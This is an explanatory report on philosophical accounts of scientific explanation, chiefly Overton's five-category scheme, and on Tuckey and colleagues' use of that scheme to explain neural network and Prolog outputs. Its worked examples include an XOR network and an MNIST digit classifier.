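# Explaining AI systems as scientists explain phenomena: kinds, entities and causal models

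## Scientific explanation and neural networks: the basics

An image classifier is a program that takes in a photograph and returns a label from a fixed list, such as "cat", "dog" or "horse". Many classifiers are artificial neural networks, which are large assemblies of simple arithmetic units whose settings are learned from examples rather than written by a programmer. People who rely on such a program, or who have just seen it make a mistake, often want to know why it gave a particular label, such as why it called a certain image a cat.

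If a neural network labels a picture "cat", one possible explanation is that the animal has pointed ears, and another is that the company trained the network on a lot of cats. A scientist would treat the label as an event, like a ball falling or a solution turning acid, and look for the facts and general relationships that account for it. *A general framework for scientifically inspired explanations in AI* (Tuckey, Russo and Broda, 2020) proposes explaining AI systems in this way. It treats a prediction as an observed physical phenomenon and divides the program into entities, which are particular things such as one neuron in one network. Entities belong to kinds, and models describe how things of a given kind behave.

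Engineers commonly use "model" to mean the network itself. This report follows Tuckey and colleagues in distinguishing the two terms. "Network" means a trained neural network, and "model" means a description of how kinds and their properties depend on one another, whether in an equation, a diagram or a few sentences of prose. For example, the equation for a pendulum's swing is a model of the pendulum.

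In the philosophy of science, the explanandum is the thing to be explained, and the explanans is what explains it. *Studies in the Logic of Explanation* (Hempel and Oppenheim, 1948) defined the explanandum narrowly, as the sentence that describes a phenomenon rather than the phenomenon itself. *Deductive Nomological vs. Statistical Explanation* (Hempel, 1962) let the word cover either one, which is more convenient. In the cat example, the explanandum is that the network returned "cat" for this image. It is harder to settle what belongs in the explanans, and philosophers have given quite different answers.

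### Four accounts of explanation

Carl Hempel held that to explain an event is to deduce it from laws. In the version he published with Oppenheim, the premises, called the explanans, are statements of particular conditions, C1 to Ck, and general laws, L1 to Lr. A description of the event, the explanandum E, must follow logically from them. The deduction must need the laws, the explanans must be testable by observation or experiment, and its sentences must be true. One of their examples is a thermometer plunged into hot water, whose mercury dips before it rises. The glass warms first and expands, so the mercury has more room and sinks. Then the heat reaches the mercury, which expands more than glass does. Anyone who knew the laws of thermal expansion and the facts about the tube could have predicted the dip. Hempel and Oppenheim required that every full explanation could have served as a prediction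 in this way.

Hempel's deductive account counts some arguments as explanations when they explain nothing. In Wesley Salmon's well-known counterexample, a man takes birth control pills. No man who takes them becomes pregnant, so it follows that he will not, but the pills have nothing to do with it. Similarly, one can deduce a coming storm from a falling barometer and the regularity that links the two without explaining the storm. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of Explanation*, Hempel replied that these are merely pragmatic matters, outside the scope of a philosophical analysis. Few later philosophers accepted this reply.

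Salmon's own remedy was to look for physical connections. Salmon (2000), in *Causation*, defined causal processes as those that carry a conserved quantity, such as energy, momentum or electric charge, from one place to another. Two processes interact when they meet and exchange some of that quantity. When a child hits a baseball and it breaks a window, the bat interacts with the ball, the ball carries momentum to the window, and the ball interacts with the pane. A shadow sliding along a wall is not a causal process because it carries no conserved quantity. Salmon granted that people single out one event as "the cause" according to their interests, but insisted that the underlying web of processes exists regardless. Critics have objected that the web alone does not determine which of its features are relevant to the phenomenon being explained.

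Biologists seldom have universal laws to deduce from. *Thinking about Mechanisms* (Machamer, Darden and Craver, 2000) starts from biological practice and defines a mechanism as "entities and activities organized such that they are productive of regular changes" from a starting condition to a finishing one. At a synapse, for example, one nerve cell releases neurotransmitter molecules, which diffuse across the gap and bind to receptors, changing the voltage of the second cell. The cells, molecules and receptors are entities, while releasing, diffusing and binding are activities. Explaining the transmission means describing how these activities produce it, leaving no step unexplained. If a diagram runs A → B → C and nobody can say what activity one of the arrows stands for, the explanation is incomplete at that point.

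James Woodward's account of explanation starts from experiment. Hitchcock and Woodward (2003), in *Explanatory Generalizations, Part II*, write an explanation as a set of values X1 = x1, ..., Xn = xn, a general relationship Y = g(X1, ..., Xn), and the resulting value of Y. This resembles Hempel's schema, but the relationship need not be a law and may have exceptions. It must answer "what if things had been different" questions by giving roughly the right new Y for at least some changes to the X's. Their example is a plant whose height depends on water (X1) and fertilizer (X2) by the formula Y = a1X1 + a2X2 + U, where U stands for unknown sources of error. The formula is far from a law of nature, but it explains the height provided that extra water would have made the plant taller by about the amount the formula gives. A theory of the plant's physiology would explain the height more deeply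 because it would hold under a wider range of changes.

The changes must be interventions, meaning that they affect Y only through X. Watering the plant with a high-pressure hose that damages it does not count. Salmon's pills fail the test because taking the man off them would make no difference.

Followers of Woodward and mechanists can disagree about how much the same evidence explains. Suppose a randomised trial shows that a drug causes recovery. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* gives this as an example of a causal relation without a mechanism, since the trial doesn't show how the drug works. A follower of Woodward would accept the result as a causal explanation, though a shallow one, while a mechanist would say that most of the explanation is still missing. A similar disagreement arises when someone tests a neural network by altering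 its inputs and recording its outputs.

Overton (2012), in *Explanation in Science*, surveyed these accounts and several others and found that most of them suit some sciences better than others. Deduction from laws suits fundamental physics, for example, while mechanisms suit biology. Overton looked for a structure common to them all and sorted whatever explains or needs explaining into data, entities, kinds, models and theories. Tuckey and colleagues applied this approach to AI.

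### Neurons, weights and activations

A neuron in an artificial network is a small calculation rather than a living cell. It multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds up the results and a constant (the bias), and passes the sum through a fixed function g. Tuckey and colleagues write this as g(Ax + b), where x is the list of incoming numbers, A holds the weights and b is the bias. The result is the neuron's activation on that input. A common choice for g is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0: ReLU(z) = max(0, z).

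Neurons are arranged in layers. In a simple image classifier, the first layer receives the brightness values of the pixels, each later layer receives the activations of the layer before it, and the last layer has one neuron for each label. The program returns the label whose neuron has the highest activation. Activity in one neuron raises the activation of a neuron in the next layer if the weight between them is positive, lowers it if the weight is negative, and has little effect if the weight is near zero.

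Training sets a network's weights and biases, which then stay the same for every image, while the activations are computed anew each time. This limits what can explain a difference in output. If one network labels two photographs differently, the difference must come from the images and the activations they produce, because the weights and biases were the same both times. If two networks of the same design label a single photograph differently, the difference must come from their weights or biases.

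### A network small enough to check by hand

The following network has two inputs, x1 and x2, two neurons in the middle, h1 and h2, and one output, y:

```
h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2)
h2 = ReLU(x1 + x2 - 1)
y  = h1 - 2*h2
```

All four weights from the inputs to the middle neurons are 1. The biases are 0 for h1 and -1 for h2. The output neuron has weights 1 and -2, no bias, and no ReLU. When each input is either 0 or 1, there are four cases:

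| x1 | x2 | h1 | h2 | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | ReLU(0) = 0 | ReLU(-1) = 0 | 0 - 0 = 0 |
| 0 | 1 | ReLU(1) = 1 | ReLU(0) = 0 | 1 - 0 = 1 |
| 1 | 0 | ReLU(1) = 1 | ReLU(0) = 0 | 1 - 0 = 1 |
| 1 | 1 | ReLU(2) = 2 | ReLU(1) = 1 | 2 - 2 = 0 |

The output is 1 when exactly one of the two inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise. This function is "exclusive or" (XOR). Ma (2025), in *Goodfellow Deep Learning*, follows a standard textbook in using XOR to show why networks need something like ReLU. Without it, y could only be a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant, however many neurons were chained together. For any such sum, the outputs for (0, 0) and (1, 1) have the same total as the outputs for (0, 1) and (1, 0). XOR requires the first total to be 0 and the second to be 2, so no choice of weights works.

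A textbook author chose the weights above. *6 deep feedforward networks*, a set of study notes, lists the same weights and warns that training would not necessarily produce such clean numbers. Training usually begins with random weights. The procedure, called gradient descent, runs the network on an example with a known right answer, measures the error, and moves each weight a little in the direction that reduces the error. Suppose the weight from h2 to y were -1.5 and everything else were as above. On the input (1, 1), the output would be 2 - 1.5 = 0.5, but the right answer is 0. If the error is the square of the output, its slope with respect to this weight is 2 × 0.5 × h2 = 1. With a step size of 0.1, the weight moves to -1.6, and the output on (1, 1) falls to 0.4. Real training adjusts all the weights together and repeats the step many times.

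These accounts would explain in different ways why the network outputs y = 1 for the input (1, 0). For Hempel and Oppenheim, the premises x1 = 1 and x2 = 0, together with the three equations, explain the output because they entail it, if equations that hold for a single network count as laws. Hitchcock and Woodward would not need the equations to be laws, but would want to know how y would change with different inputs. Changing x2 alone to 1, or x1 alone to 0, would have made y = 0. An explanation in the style of Machamer and colleagues would describe the steps of the computation. The first neuron counts how many inputs are 1. The second stays at 0 unless both inputs are 1, in which case its weight of -2 cancels the first neuron's count.

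All of this is easy because the network has only eight settings (six weights and two biases). A network that sorts photographs can have millions. A network that large is opaque because no person can follow its equations, even though they are all available.

### Explaining a network and explaining the world

When one person asks another "Why is this a cat?", both take the question to be about the animal. Tuckey and colleagues argue that when the question is put to an AI system, it must also be about the system, because the person asking cannot assume that they and the system share similar knowledge. The proper explanandum is that the system classified the image as one of a cat. If the photograph shows a fox, "this is a cat" is false and there is nothing to explain, but it is still true that the network called it a cat, and that has an explanation.

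The two are easier to confuse when the network's predictions are correct. Suppose x1 and x2 record the switches at the top and bottom of a staircase, 1 for up and 0 for down, and an electrician has wired the lamp to light when exactly one switch is up. The small network then predicts the lamp perfectly. By Hitchcock and Woodward's standard, the relation between inputs and output also explains the lamp's behavior a little, since flipping a switch changes the light as listed in the table. But h1 and h2 explain only the network's output. No part of the wiring adds up the raised switches and then subtracts. Another network, with h1 = ReLU(x1 - x2), h2 = ReLU(x2 - x1) and y = h1 + h2, gives the same four outputs through a different calculation, and the wiring is the same whichever network is used.

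Some inputs let a network predict a phenomenon without helping to explain it. A network trained on barometer readings, for example, might forecast storms quite well. The readings, weights and activations would explain the forecast, and moving the barometer's needle by hand would change it, but the weather would stay the same.

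## Overton's account of scientific explanation

Philosophers usually support an account of explanation with a few cases they chose themselves. Overton thought they disagreed partly because each had focused on one or two forms of explanation and overlooked the others. To avoid this, Overton drew cases at random from 781 articles that the journal *Science* published between September 2010 and September 2011. The articles contain about 1.6 million words and cover fields from astronomy to psychology.

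Overton first used a computer to count words in the articles. Some form of "explain" appeared in 45% of them. The word was about four times as frequent there as in a collection of English literature, and more than seven times as frequent as in Reuters news stories. Scientists used it cautiously, with more than a third of the uses of "explain" and "be explained" coming in phrases such as "may explain" or "cannot be explained", while fewer than 1% of the uses of "show" were similarly qualified. The word "law" and its variants appeared in only 4% of articles, against 62% for "model". This fits poorly with Hempel's view that explanations deduce events from laws, although a scientist can rely on a law without using the word.

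Word counts can't show what explains what, so Overton also analyzed 150 passages: 25 sentences containing "explain", "explains" or "explained", 100 sentences picked at random, and 25 abstracts. Overton developed the account from the 25 "explain" sentences, then tested it on the rest.

### Five categories

Overton rewrote each sentence as a string of nouns to make its structure easier to see, then sorted the things the sentence mentioned into five categories.

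| Category | What belongs in it | Examples from *Science* |
|---|---|---|
| Theories | Laws, general principles and systems of inference that scientists use to build models | Universal hydrodynamics; the mathematics of differential equations |
| Models | Abstract descriptions of how kinds and their properties depend on one another | A random-walk algorithm for the movement of mussels |
| Kinds | General classes that support claims about new instances | Lithium; *E. coli*; stars |
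| Entities | Particular things that exist for a time | The star HIP 13044; the Tagish Lake meteorite |
| Data | Statements of measurements or observations of entities | Carbon isotope ratios for a body of water in the glacial North Atlantic |

Entities include processes, periods of time and collections as well as single objects. A batch of bacteria in a flask is an entity because that particular collection has a beginning and an end. Their species is a kind, and a claim about it should also hold for bacteria that nobody has grown yet. Overton's notion of a kind is looser than the "natural kinds" of traditional philosophy, since his kinds can depend on accidents of history and allow exceptions.

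Theories are the hardest category to separate from the one next to it, models. Suppose a physicist wants to model a planet's orbit. She decides which bodies to include, lists the forces between them and chooses a set of axes. She then adds up the forces on each body along each axis and sets the total equal to the body's mass times its acceleration. The resulting equation is a model. Newton's laws and the calculus she used are theories, and they do not describe any orbit until she adds her own assumptions. The procedure she followed falls somewhere in between. Overton counts it as a theory, but admits that the boundary is vague and considered merging the two categories.

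### Core relations and forms

Four relations connect each category to the next:

```
theory --justifies--> model --models--> kind
kind --instantiated by--> entity --measured by--> data
```

An explanation can also connect two things in the same category. One entity may cause a change in another, one kind may be a subkind of another, or two sets of data may be correlated. One theory may unify others, and one model may be a special case of another. Overton calls these "core relations".

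The explanans and the explanandum can each belong to any of the five categories, which gives 25 possible forms. Overton names each form with the explanans first, so in a model-kind explanation a model explains something about a kind. Four forms connect neighboring categories and five stay within one category. The other 16 are combinations of these.

The core relation is only part of an explanation. Suppose a thermometer reads 39°C because a patient has a fever. Most facts about the patient and the reading, such as the time of day or the handwriting on the chart, are irrelevant to the explanation. One quality of the patient, a high temperature, explains one quality of the data, a high number. Overton calls this link between qualities the explain-relation. In every science, it means that if the first quality had been different, the second might have been different too.

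The core relation connects the patient's fever to the thermometer reading, and here it is measurement. If the nurse had put the thermometer in someone else's mouth, this patient's fever would not explain the reading, even if both people had a temperature of exactly 39°C. In other explanations the core relation is causing or modeling. Overton accounts for the variety of philosophical theories of explanation by saying that philosophers described different core relations and took each to be the whole of explanation.

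A chain from theory to data must pass through every category in between, although a scientist may leave some of them unmentioned. Overton gives a separate reason for each step:

- **From a kind to data, by way of an entity.** An astronomer can measure the mass of a star, but the kind "star" has no mass to measure.
- **From a model to an entity, by way of a kind.** A model of one star's brightness would apply equally well to any other star with the same mass and radius. It is therefore a model of that kind of star, and applies to this one because this one belongs to the kind.
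- **From a theory to a kind, by way of a model.** The law of gravitation says nothing definite about a class of orbits until someone has fixed the parameters and added assumptions. Overton finds this step the hardest to defend, because scientists rarely mention the theory and the model separately.

### A worked case: the clock of cyanobacteria

One of the 25 "explain" sentences comes from *Light-Driven Changes in Energy Metabolism Directly Entrain the Cyanobacterial Circadian Oscillator* (Rust, Golden and O'Shea, 2011). Cyanobacteria are microbes that live by photosynthesis. Like many organisms, they have a circadian clock, an internal rhythm of about 24 hours. Daylight synchronizes this clock with the cycle of day and night, a process biologists call entrainment.

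In the species that Rust and colleagues studied, the clock consists of three proteins. One of them, KaiC, attaches phosphate groups to itself and removes them again in a daily cycle. It takes the phosphate from ATP, the molecule that supplies a cell with energy. The three proteins will keep the cycle going in a test tube if they have ATP. Cyanobacteria need light to make most of their ATP, so Rust and colleagues suspected that darkness resets the clock by cutting the energy supply.

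They kept live cultures in the dark for eight hours. ATP normally made up about 85% of the combined amount of ATP and ADP, its spent form, but in the dark its share fell to nearly 50%. The clock shifted if the darkness came during the bacteria's day and hardly moved if it came during their night. Adding ADP to the test-tube clock for about five hours produced similar shifts. Further tests showed that ADP slows the attachment of phosphate and has no detectable effect on its removal. The rate of attachment roughly followed this formula:

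```
rate = k * T / (T + K*D)
```

T and D are the concentrations of ATP and ADP, k is the rate when there is no ADP, and K measures how strongly ADP competes with ATP. If K is 1, equal amounts of ATP and ADP cut the rate in half. Rust and colleagues estimated K at 0.76, give or take 0.15, which would leave the rate at about 57% of k. They added the effect to an existing mathematical model of the clock, set K to 1, and simulated five hours with equal amounts of ATP and ADP. The model reproduced the large daytime shifts, but it required a K at the upper end of the estimated range, which is a small weakness in the fit.

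Their abstract concludes that this effect "is sufficient to quantitatively explain entrainment" of the clock. Overton breaks the explanation down like this, in slightly simplified wording:

| | Explanans | Explanandum |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | The concentration | The rate |
| Core | of ADP, in the model of phosphate attachment in circadian clocks | of entrainment, in measurements of the clocks in a sample |
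| Shared base | of cyanobacteria | of cyanobacteria |

This is a model-data explanation. The model describes a kind, the circadian clocks of cyanobacteria. The clocks in the laboratory's cultures are instances of that kind, and the data are measurements of them. The explain-relation holds because the shift depends on the ADP. When Rust and colleagues added less ADP, or left it in for a shorter time, the shift was smaller. If the measurements had come from an organism with a different clock, the model would not have explained them, however well they fit it.

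However, the sentence Overton analyzed does not mention measurements, a sample or a rate. Overton added all three, reasoning that a model can only "quantitatively explain" something if its predictions match measured quantities. That is a fair reading, but without the additions, the sentence would be a model-kind explanation. The rate isn't quite right, since Rust and colleagues measured how many hours the clock had shifted rather than how fast it became entrained.

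### How often each form occurs

Overton's account fitted 22 of the 25 "explain" sentences. One exception was a physics paper's "as explained above", which only refers back to a description. In another, new information about a protein's structure "explains the previous mutagenesis study". Overton set this sentence aside as outside the account's scope, although it looks like an ordinary scientific explanation.

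Some of the 22 sentences contained more than one explanation, for a total of 29:

| Form (explanans first) | Explanations |
|---|---|
| Model-kind | 9 |
| Model-data | 5 |
| Entity-entity | 3 |
| Kind-kind | 3 |
| Theory-data | 2 |
| Entity-data | 2 |
| Theory-kind, theory-entity, model-entity, kind-entity, kind-data | 1 each |
| All other forms | 0 |

Model-kind explanations were the most common, with nine cases, followed by model-data with five. One model-kind case explained why small pockets of stem cells in the intestine eventually descend from a single cell, using a model in which the stem cells are all equivalent and one multiplies whenever another is lost. In one of the three entity-entity cases, researchers attributed differences between fragments of the Tagish Lake meteorite to uneven changes in the body they came from.

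Of the 100 random sentences, 29 contained an explanation and 23 contained what Overton calls an evidential claim, with one sentence containing both. In an evidential claim, scientists infer an explanation from the thing it explains. For example, geologists took the composition of a carbonate rock about 445 million years old as evidence that sea level had dropped, since the drop would explain the composition. Overton regards such claims as inferences to the best explanation but doesn't fully analyze them. The main claim was an explanation in 14 of the 25 abstracts and an evidential claim in the other 11.

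Overton found 85 explanations in the 150 passages, of which 24 were model-kind. Overton also reports that each of the 25 forms occurs at least once, but this is true only if evidential claims count, since just 14 forms occur as explanations.

### Problems with the evidence

The figure of 22 out of 25 is a weak test, because Overton designed the account to fit those sentences. The random sentences were new, but nobody decided beforehand which of them were explanations. If a sentence didn't fit, Overton could conclude that it wasn't an explanation, so none of them could have counted against the account. The 29% is an estimate of how common explanations are if the account is correct, and with only 100 sentences its sampling error is about nine percentage points either way.

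Overton also counted sentences with verbs such as "induced", "protected" and even "inspired" as explanations. A reader who distinguishes reporting a cause from explaining something would count fewer explanations.

Overton coded all the passages alone and acknowledged that there is no algorithm for doing so. A second coder might well have disagreed about the implicit steps. One sentence is about how precipitation can explain why patches of Saturn's moon Titan brightened. Overton took "precipitation" to refer to a body of theory about how liquids circulate and recorded a theory-data explanation, although the word sounds like the name of a kind. By Overton's account, theories never appear explicitly in the 25 "explain" sentences, so all four theory explanations in the table depend on additions of this sort.

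The direction of explanation in the table is consistent, with the explanans always at least as general as the explanandum. For the "explain" sentences this is a real finding, because the scientists themselves marked them as explanations by using that word. In the other two groups, Overton used the direction of a claim to help decide whether it was explanatory or evidential, so the pattern there is partly a product of the method.

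Finally, all the articles came from one year of one journal, and *Science* publishes unusually short papers with striking results. Explanations that take several paragraphs would not fit in single sentences, which may be why Overton found no examples of unification. Some fields, including economics and engineering, contributed no passages. Computer science and mathematics together contributed one sentence, which contained no explanation, so the study offers no direct support for extending the account to AI.

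### Comparison with Woodward

Overton's account is closest to Woodward's. Both rely on what would have happened if things had been different, but Woodward considers only interventions on causes, whereas Overton sees no reason to restrict explanation to causes. Overton's account can therefore cover cases that Woodward's handles badly. In one of the random sentences, for example, physicists say that the orbitals of copper atoms largely determine the shape of the electron wave functions in a type of superconductor. The wave functions depend on the orbitals, but it would be odd to say that the orbitals cause them.

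Woodward's and Overton's accounts also describe the bacterial clock differently. For Woodward, the amount of ADP is the cause, the shift is the effect, and the model describes how one depends on the other. Overton makes the model part of the explanans. This matches how scientists talk, but it is the ADP in the cell, not the model's equations, that slows the clock protein down.

Woodward's version also makes it clearer what to test. If darkness resets the clock only by cutting the energy supply, it should not reset the clock in cells that have another source of energy. UChicago Medicine's *Bacterial circadian clocks set by metabolism, not light* describes a 2015 experiment of this kind, in which researchers engineered cyanobacteria to feed on sugar and found that the clock then responded to metabolism but not to light or dark.

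Because Overton accepts other kinds of dependence, the account also admits some doubtful explanations. The only two data-data cases come from a study of rats in which the strength of a brain rhythm rose and fell with a score for the firing pattern of certain neurons. Overton accepts a correlation like this as a core relation as long as it is more than a coincidence. But the correlation between barometer readings and storms is also more than a coincidence. If the barometer had held steady, there would probably have been no storm. Woodward's requirement of an intervention rules out explaining the storm by the barometer reading. The correlation meets Overton's requirement, though, which is only that it support reasoning about what would have been different.

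### True explanations and good ones

Setiawan, Klement and colleagues (2010) wrote another of the 25 sentences in *A Giant Planet Around a Metal-poor Star of Extragalactic Origin*. They reported a planet orbiting the star HIP 13044 because the star's velocity toward and away from Earth seemed to vary every 16.2 days. Pulsations in the star could have produced a similar pattern, so they also checked its brightness, which varied over periods of 1.4 and 3.5 days but not 16. In the sampled sentence, they suggest that oscillations of the star might explain those shorter-period signals. Overton coded the sentence as a theory-data explanation but mistakenly described the planet search as a search for dips in brightness.

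The planet was meant to explain the 16-day variation. That explanation fits Overton's scheme because one entity pulls on another and astronomers measure the result. But Jones and Jenkins (2014), in *No evidence of the planet orbiting the extremely metal-poor extragalactic star HIP13044*, looked for the variation and did not find it. They put the probability of missing a real signal of that size below 1 in 10,000.

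On Overton's account, the explanation fails if there is no planet, because nothing then stands in the required causal relation to the star. But classifying the sentence doesn't reveal this, because a false explanation can have the same form as a true one. Overton's figures therefore measure how often scientists offer explanations, correct or not. Overton even kept a sentence from a psychology paper on stereotyping after one of its authors, D. A. Stapel, had admitted to widespread scientific misconduct, because Overton's study was about the structure of explanations and not their truth.

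Overton also does not say what makes one true explanation better than another. A year after the clock paper, Kim, Vinyard and colleagues found that a second signal can reset the bacterial clock (*Oxidized quinones signal onset of darkness directly to the cyanobacterial circadian oscillator*, 2012). Quinones, molecules that carry electrons during photosynthesis, oxidize abruptly when the light goes out, whereas the ratio of ATP to ADP falls over several hours. Together, these changes indicate when darkness began and how long it has lasted. A model with both signals would explain more about how the bacteria keep time than one with ADP alone, but in Overton's scheme the two explanations would have the same form.

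## Applying the account to AI systems

Tuckey and colleagues wanted to build a program that could explain an AI system's prediction to someone who knows nothing about how the system works. They modeled its explanations on a conversation between a teacher and a student. The student asks why a ball fell, and the teacher answers that the student dropped it and the earth attracted it. The student then asks why the earth attracted it, and the teacher cites the law of gravity. Tuckey and colleagues call each answer an individual explanation and the whole exchange a composed explanation.

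To hold such a conversation, the program needs a searchable description of the AI system. Tuckey and colleagues organized this description using Overton's five categories. They looked beyond AI for ideas, as suggested in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017), a survey of work on explanation in philosophy and the social sciences that also describes Overton's account. They expected categories that fit many sciences to fit many types of AI system too. They also assumed that ordinary users would be more comfortable with a scientific explanation than with one in the technical terms of AI.

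### The network as the phenomenon

Each category has different contents when the phenomenon to be explained is the network's classification rather than the animal in the image. Tuckey and colleagues propose observing the network while it makes a prediction, as a physicist might observe a falling ball. They consider but reject a "naive" version in which the kinds are cats and dogs and the entities are the animals in the photographs.

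| Category | If the question is about the animal | If the question is about the network |
|---|---|---|
| Data | The photograph | The input image, every neuron's activation, the values of the weights and biases, and the label returned |
| Entities | The animal in the photograph | This particular network, each of its neurons, weights and biases, the image and the output |
| Kinds | Cat, dog, horse | The network's architecture (its arrangement of neurons and connections), neurons, and parameters (weights and biases) |
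| Models | Hard to define | The equation g(Ax + b) for a neuron's activation, and the equations that adjust the weights during training |
| Theories | Hard to define | Gradient descent and backpropagation, the standard method of calculating how the error depends on each weight |

Two networks with the same architecture but different weights are separate entities of the same kind. Tuckey and colleagues identify a network by its weights at the moment of the prediction, so retraining it produces a different entity. Other choices are up to the designer, such as whether all neurons belong to a single kind or each position in the architecture has its own.

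A single question can have answers from different categories. In a chemistry example from Tuckey and colleagues, students add sulfuric acid to water and watch the pH fall from 7 to 5. If someone asks why, pointing to the extra hydrogen ions (H+) gives an entity-data explanation, and citing the equation pH = -log[H+] gives a model-data one. The equation also held when the pH was 7, so it explains the drop only when combined with the fact that the hydrogen ion concentration rose a hundredfold.

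Tuckey and colleagues give a similar pair of answers for neural networks. An entity-entity explanation of a neuron's activation points to the activations of neurons in the previous layer. A model-entity explanation gives the equation used to compute the activation, which is again the same for every image.

### Kinds, relations and models in software

Tuckey and colleagues implemented the proposal with object-oriented programming, in which a programmer writes a template, called a class, and the program creates objects from it. Each class represents a kind and each object an entity. They define a kind as a set (N, C, V):

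- **N** is the kind's name.
- **C** holds the characteristics that have the same value for every instance.
- **V** holds placeholders for the characteristics that vary.

For the kind "Neuron", C is empty and V contains an activation, a layer number, a position in the layer and a name. For "Parameter", V contains a value, a layer, a name and the positions i and j of the two neurons it connects. This definition fits weights but not biases, since a bias belongs to only one neuron.

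An entity-entity relation has seven parts, (N, En_t, Ed_t, En, Ed, R, P). The right-hand column gives the values for a link between two neurons, with positions chosen for illustration:

| Part | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| N | Name of the relation | NeuronToNeuronActivation |
| En_t | Kind and characteristic of the explanans | Neuron, activation |
| Ed_t | Kind and characteristic of the explanandum | Neuron, activation |
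| En | The particular explanans | Neuron 300 in layer 0 |
| Ed | The particular explanandum | Neuron 12 in layer 1 |
| R | Reason, in ordinary language | The lower neuron's activation "participated in the computation" of the higher one's |
| P | Priority, which decides what the user sees first | 0 |

A model has five parts, (N, C, R, MoF, S). The letters C and R have new meanings here:

| Part | Meaning | Example |
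|---|---|---|
| N | Name of the model | Neuron activation |
| C | Context: the kinds involved and their state beforehand | A neuron, the neurons in the layer below it, and the parameters between them |
| R | Result: what changes | The neuron's activation |
| MoF | "Model of": the characteristic that the model is about, which speeds up the search | Neuron, activation |
| S | Story: how the context leads to the result | The equation g(Ax + b) |

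The story can also be a graph or a few sentences of prose. Tuckey and colleagues print the equation without the weights in their appendix, presumably by mistake. The omission would not change how the explanation program runs, because the program displays the story to the user but takes the activations from the network. An error in a handwritten model could therefore go unnoticed.

The designer writes the kinds, relations and models in advance. When the network makes a prediction, the explanation program creates an object for every neuron and parameter, copies in their values and links the objects. From then on, the user interacts only with the explanation program.

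### Questioning a digit classifier

Tuckey and colleagues' first example is a network that classifies images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Layer 0 has 784 neurons, one for each pixel of a 28-by-28 image. Layer 1 has 30 neurons, and layer 2 has 10, one for each digit. They treat the network's answer as a separate entity.

Every neuron connects to every neuron in the next layer, which makes 784 × 30 + 30 × 10 = 23,820 connections. Leaving out biases, the explanation program must create:

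| What the program creates | Number |
|---|---|
| Neurons | 824 |
| Parameters | 23,820 |
| Links from neuron to neuron | 23,820 |
| Links from parameter to neuron | 23,820 |
| Links from output neurons to the answer | 10 |

The designer also supplies 41 models: an equation for each of the 40 neurons in layers 1 and 2, and a rule for choosing the highest output.

Users can first ask why an entity's characteristic has a particular value, and receive entity-entity relations. They can then ask about one of those relations, and receive a model. Tuckey and colleagues put relations before models because a 1993 survey by Hilary Johnson and Peter Johnson suggested that experts teaching a task to novices give facts before procedures.

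To answer a question about the value of an entity's characteristic, the program finds every relation with that entity and characteristic as its explanandum. It drops any that the user has already seen and returns those with the highest priority. The rest appear only if the user asks the same question again.

To answer a question about a relation, the program searches for models that fit the kinds involved. A model's context must include the kinds of both the explanandum and the explanans, and its result must include the explanandum's kind. For a link between two neurons, all 40 activation equations meet these conditions, since each uses neurons to calculate a neuron's activation. The program must therefore also compare the layers and positions in the context to find the right equation.

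Suppose the network classifies an image as a 7 and the user wants to know why. The conversation could go like this:

1. The user asks why the answer is 7. The program returns 10 links, one from each output neuron.
2. The user asks about the activation of the output neuron for 7. The program returns 30 links from neurons in layer 1 and 30 from parameters.
3. The user asks about the activation of one of those 30 neurons. The program returns 784 links from pixels and 784 from parameters.
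4. The user asks about one of the 1,568 links. The program returns the equation for the neuron's activation.

All 1,568 links in the third step have priority 0, so they tie for first and the program returns them together. Every pixel link has the same stock sentence as its reason, and the parameter links have a nearly identical one. Even if "participated in the computation" is a causal claim, it is equally true of a pixel in the middle of the 7 and a blank one in the corner.

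Setting the priorities differently would not help much. Tuckey and colleagues meant them to rank types of relation, such as pixel links ahead of parameter links. All links of one type have the same priority, so the user would first get 784 links and then, after asking again, the other 784.

The long answer is correct. Together with the bias and the equation, the 1,568 values entail the neuron's activation, as Hempel's account requires. The same method works well on the small XOR network described earlier. If a user asks why y = 0 for the input (1, 1), the program finds only four links, from h1 = 2, h2 = 1 and the weights 1 and -2. With the equation, the user can see that 2 - 2 = 0 and that h2 has canceled h1. The digit classifier's answer has the same form, but nobody can see a pattern in 1,568 numbers, so somebody has to pick out the important ones or summarize them.

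Tuckey and colleagues acknowledge, citing Miller, that people explain selectively. Their program, however, leaves the selection to the user, who can follow up any link but has little basis for choosing one.

A simple improvement would be to rank the links by how much each pixel adds to the sum. A pixel with an activation of 0.9 and a weight of 1.5 adds 1.35. Another with an activation of 0.5 and a weight of -0.1 subtracts only 0.05, and a blank pixel with an activation of 0 adds nothing. This would shorten the list, but a list of pixels may still not mean much to the user.

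Tuckey and colleagues suggest adding an existing technique, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). It works backward from the network's output, giving each neuron and finally each pixel a share of the credit. The result is a saliency map, an image that highlights the pixels with the largest shares. The user could then ask about both the prediction and the equations behind the map, which would help with selection. However, Tuckey and colleagues would put the map into the system as an explanans of the output, which reverses the actual dependence. The map is derived from the output, and the network would have given the same answer without the map.

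### A second example: Prolog

Tuckey and colleagues also applied the framework to Prolog, a programming language based on logic. A Prolog program consists of facts and rules, and a solver works out whether a given statement follows from them. The staircase lamp from earlier, which is on when exactly one of its two switches is up, could be written like this:

```
up(top).
down(bottom).
lamp_on :- up(top), down(bottom).
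lamp_on :- down(top), up(bottom).
```

The first two lines are facts. The third is a rule that the lamp is on if the top switch is up and the bottom switch is down. The part before the symbol `:-` is the rule's head, and the part after it is the body.

There are two kinds in this example, predicates (statements such as `up(top)`) and rules. There are three types of relation, and they would give a user these answers:

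- **Why is `lamp_on` true?** It is the head of a rule that the solver used.
- **Why did the solver use that rule?** `up(top)`, in its body, is true, and so is `down(bottom)`.
- **Why is `up(top)` true?** It is a fact in the program.

Asking about one of these relations adds very little. For example, the model behind the first answer is that a rule, when used, makes the predicate in its head true. Tuckey and colleagues acknowledge that these models are just abstract versions of the relations.

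These answers are much easier to follow than the digit classifier's, partly because the program is short and partly because the explanation leaves out what the solver did not need, such as the second lamp rule. Even in a long proof, a question about one rule would return only the statements in that rule's body. In the digit classifier, every pixel enters the calculation for every neuron in layer 1, whatever the image, so a list of everything used would leave nothing out.

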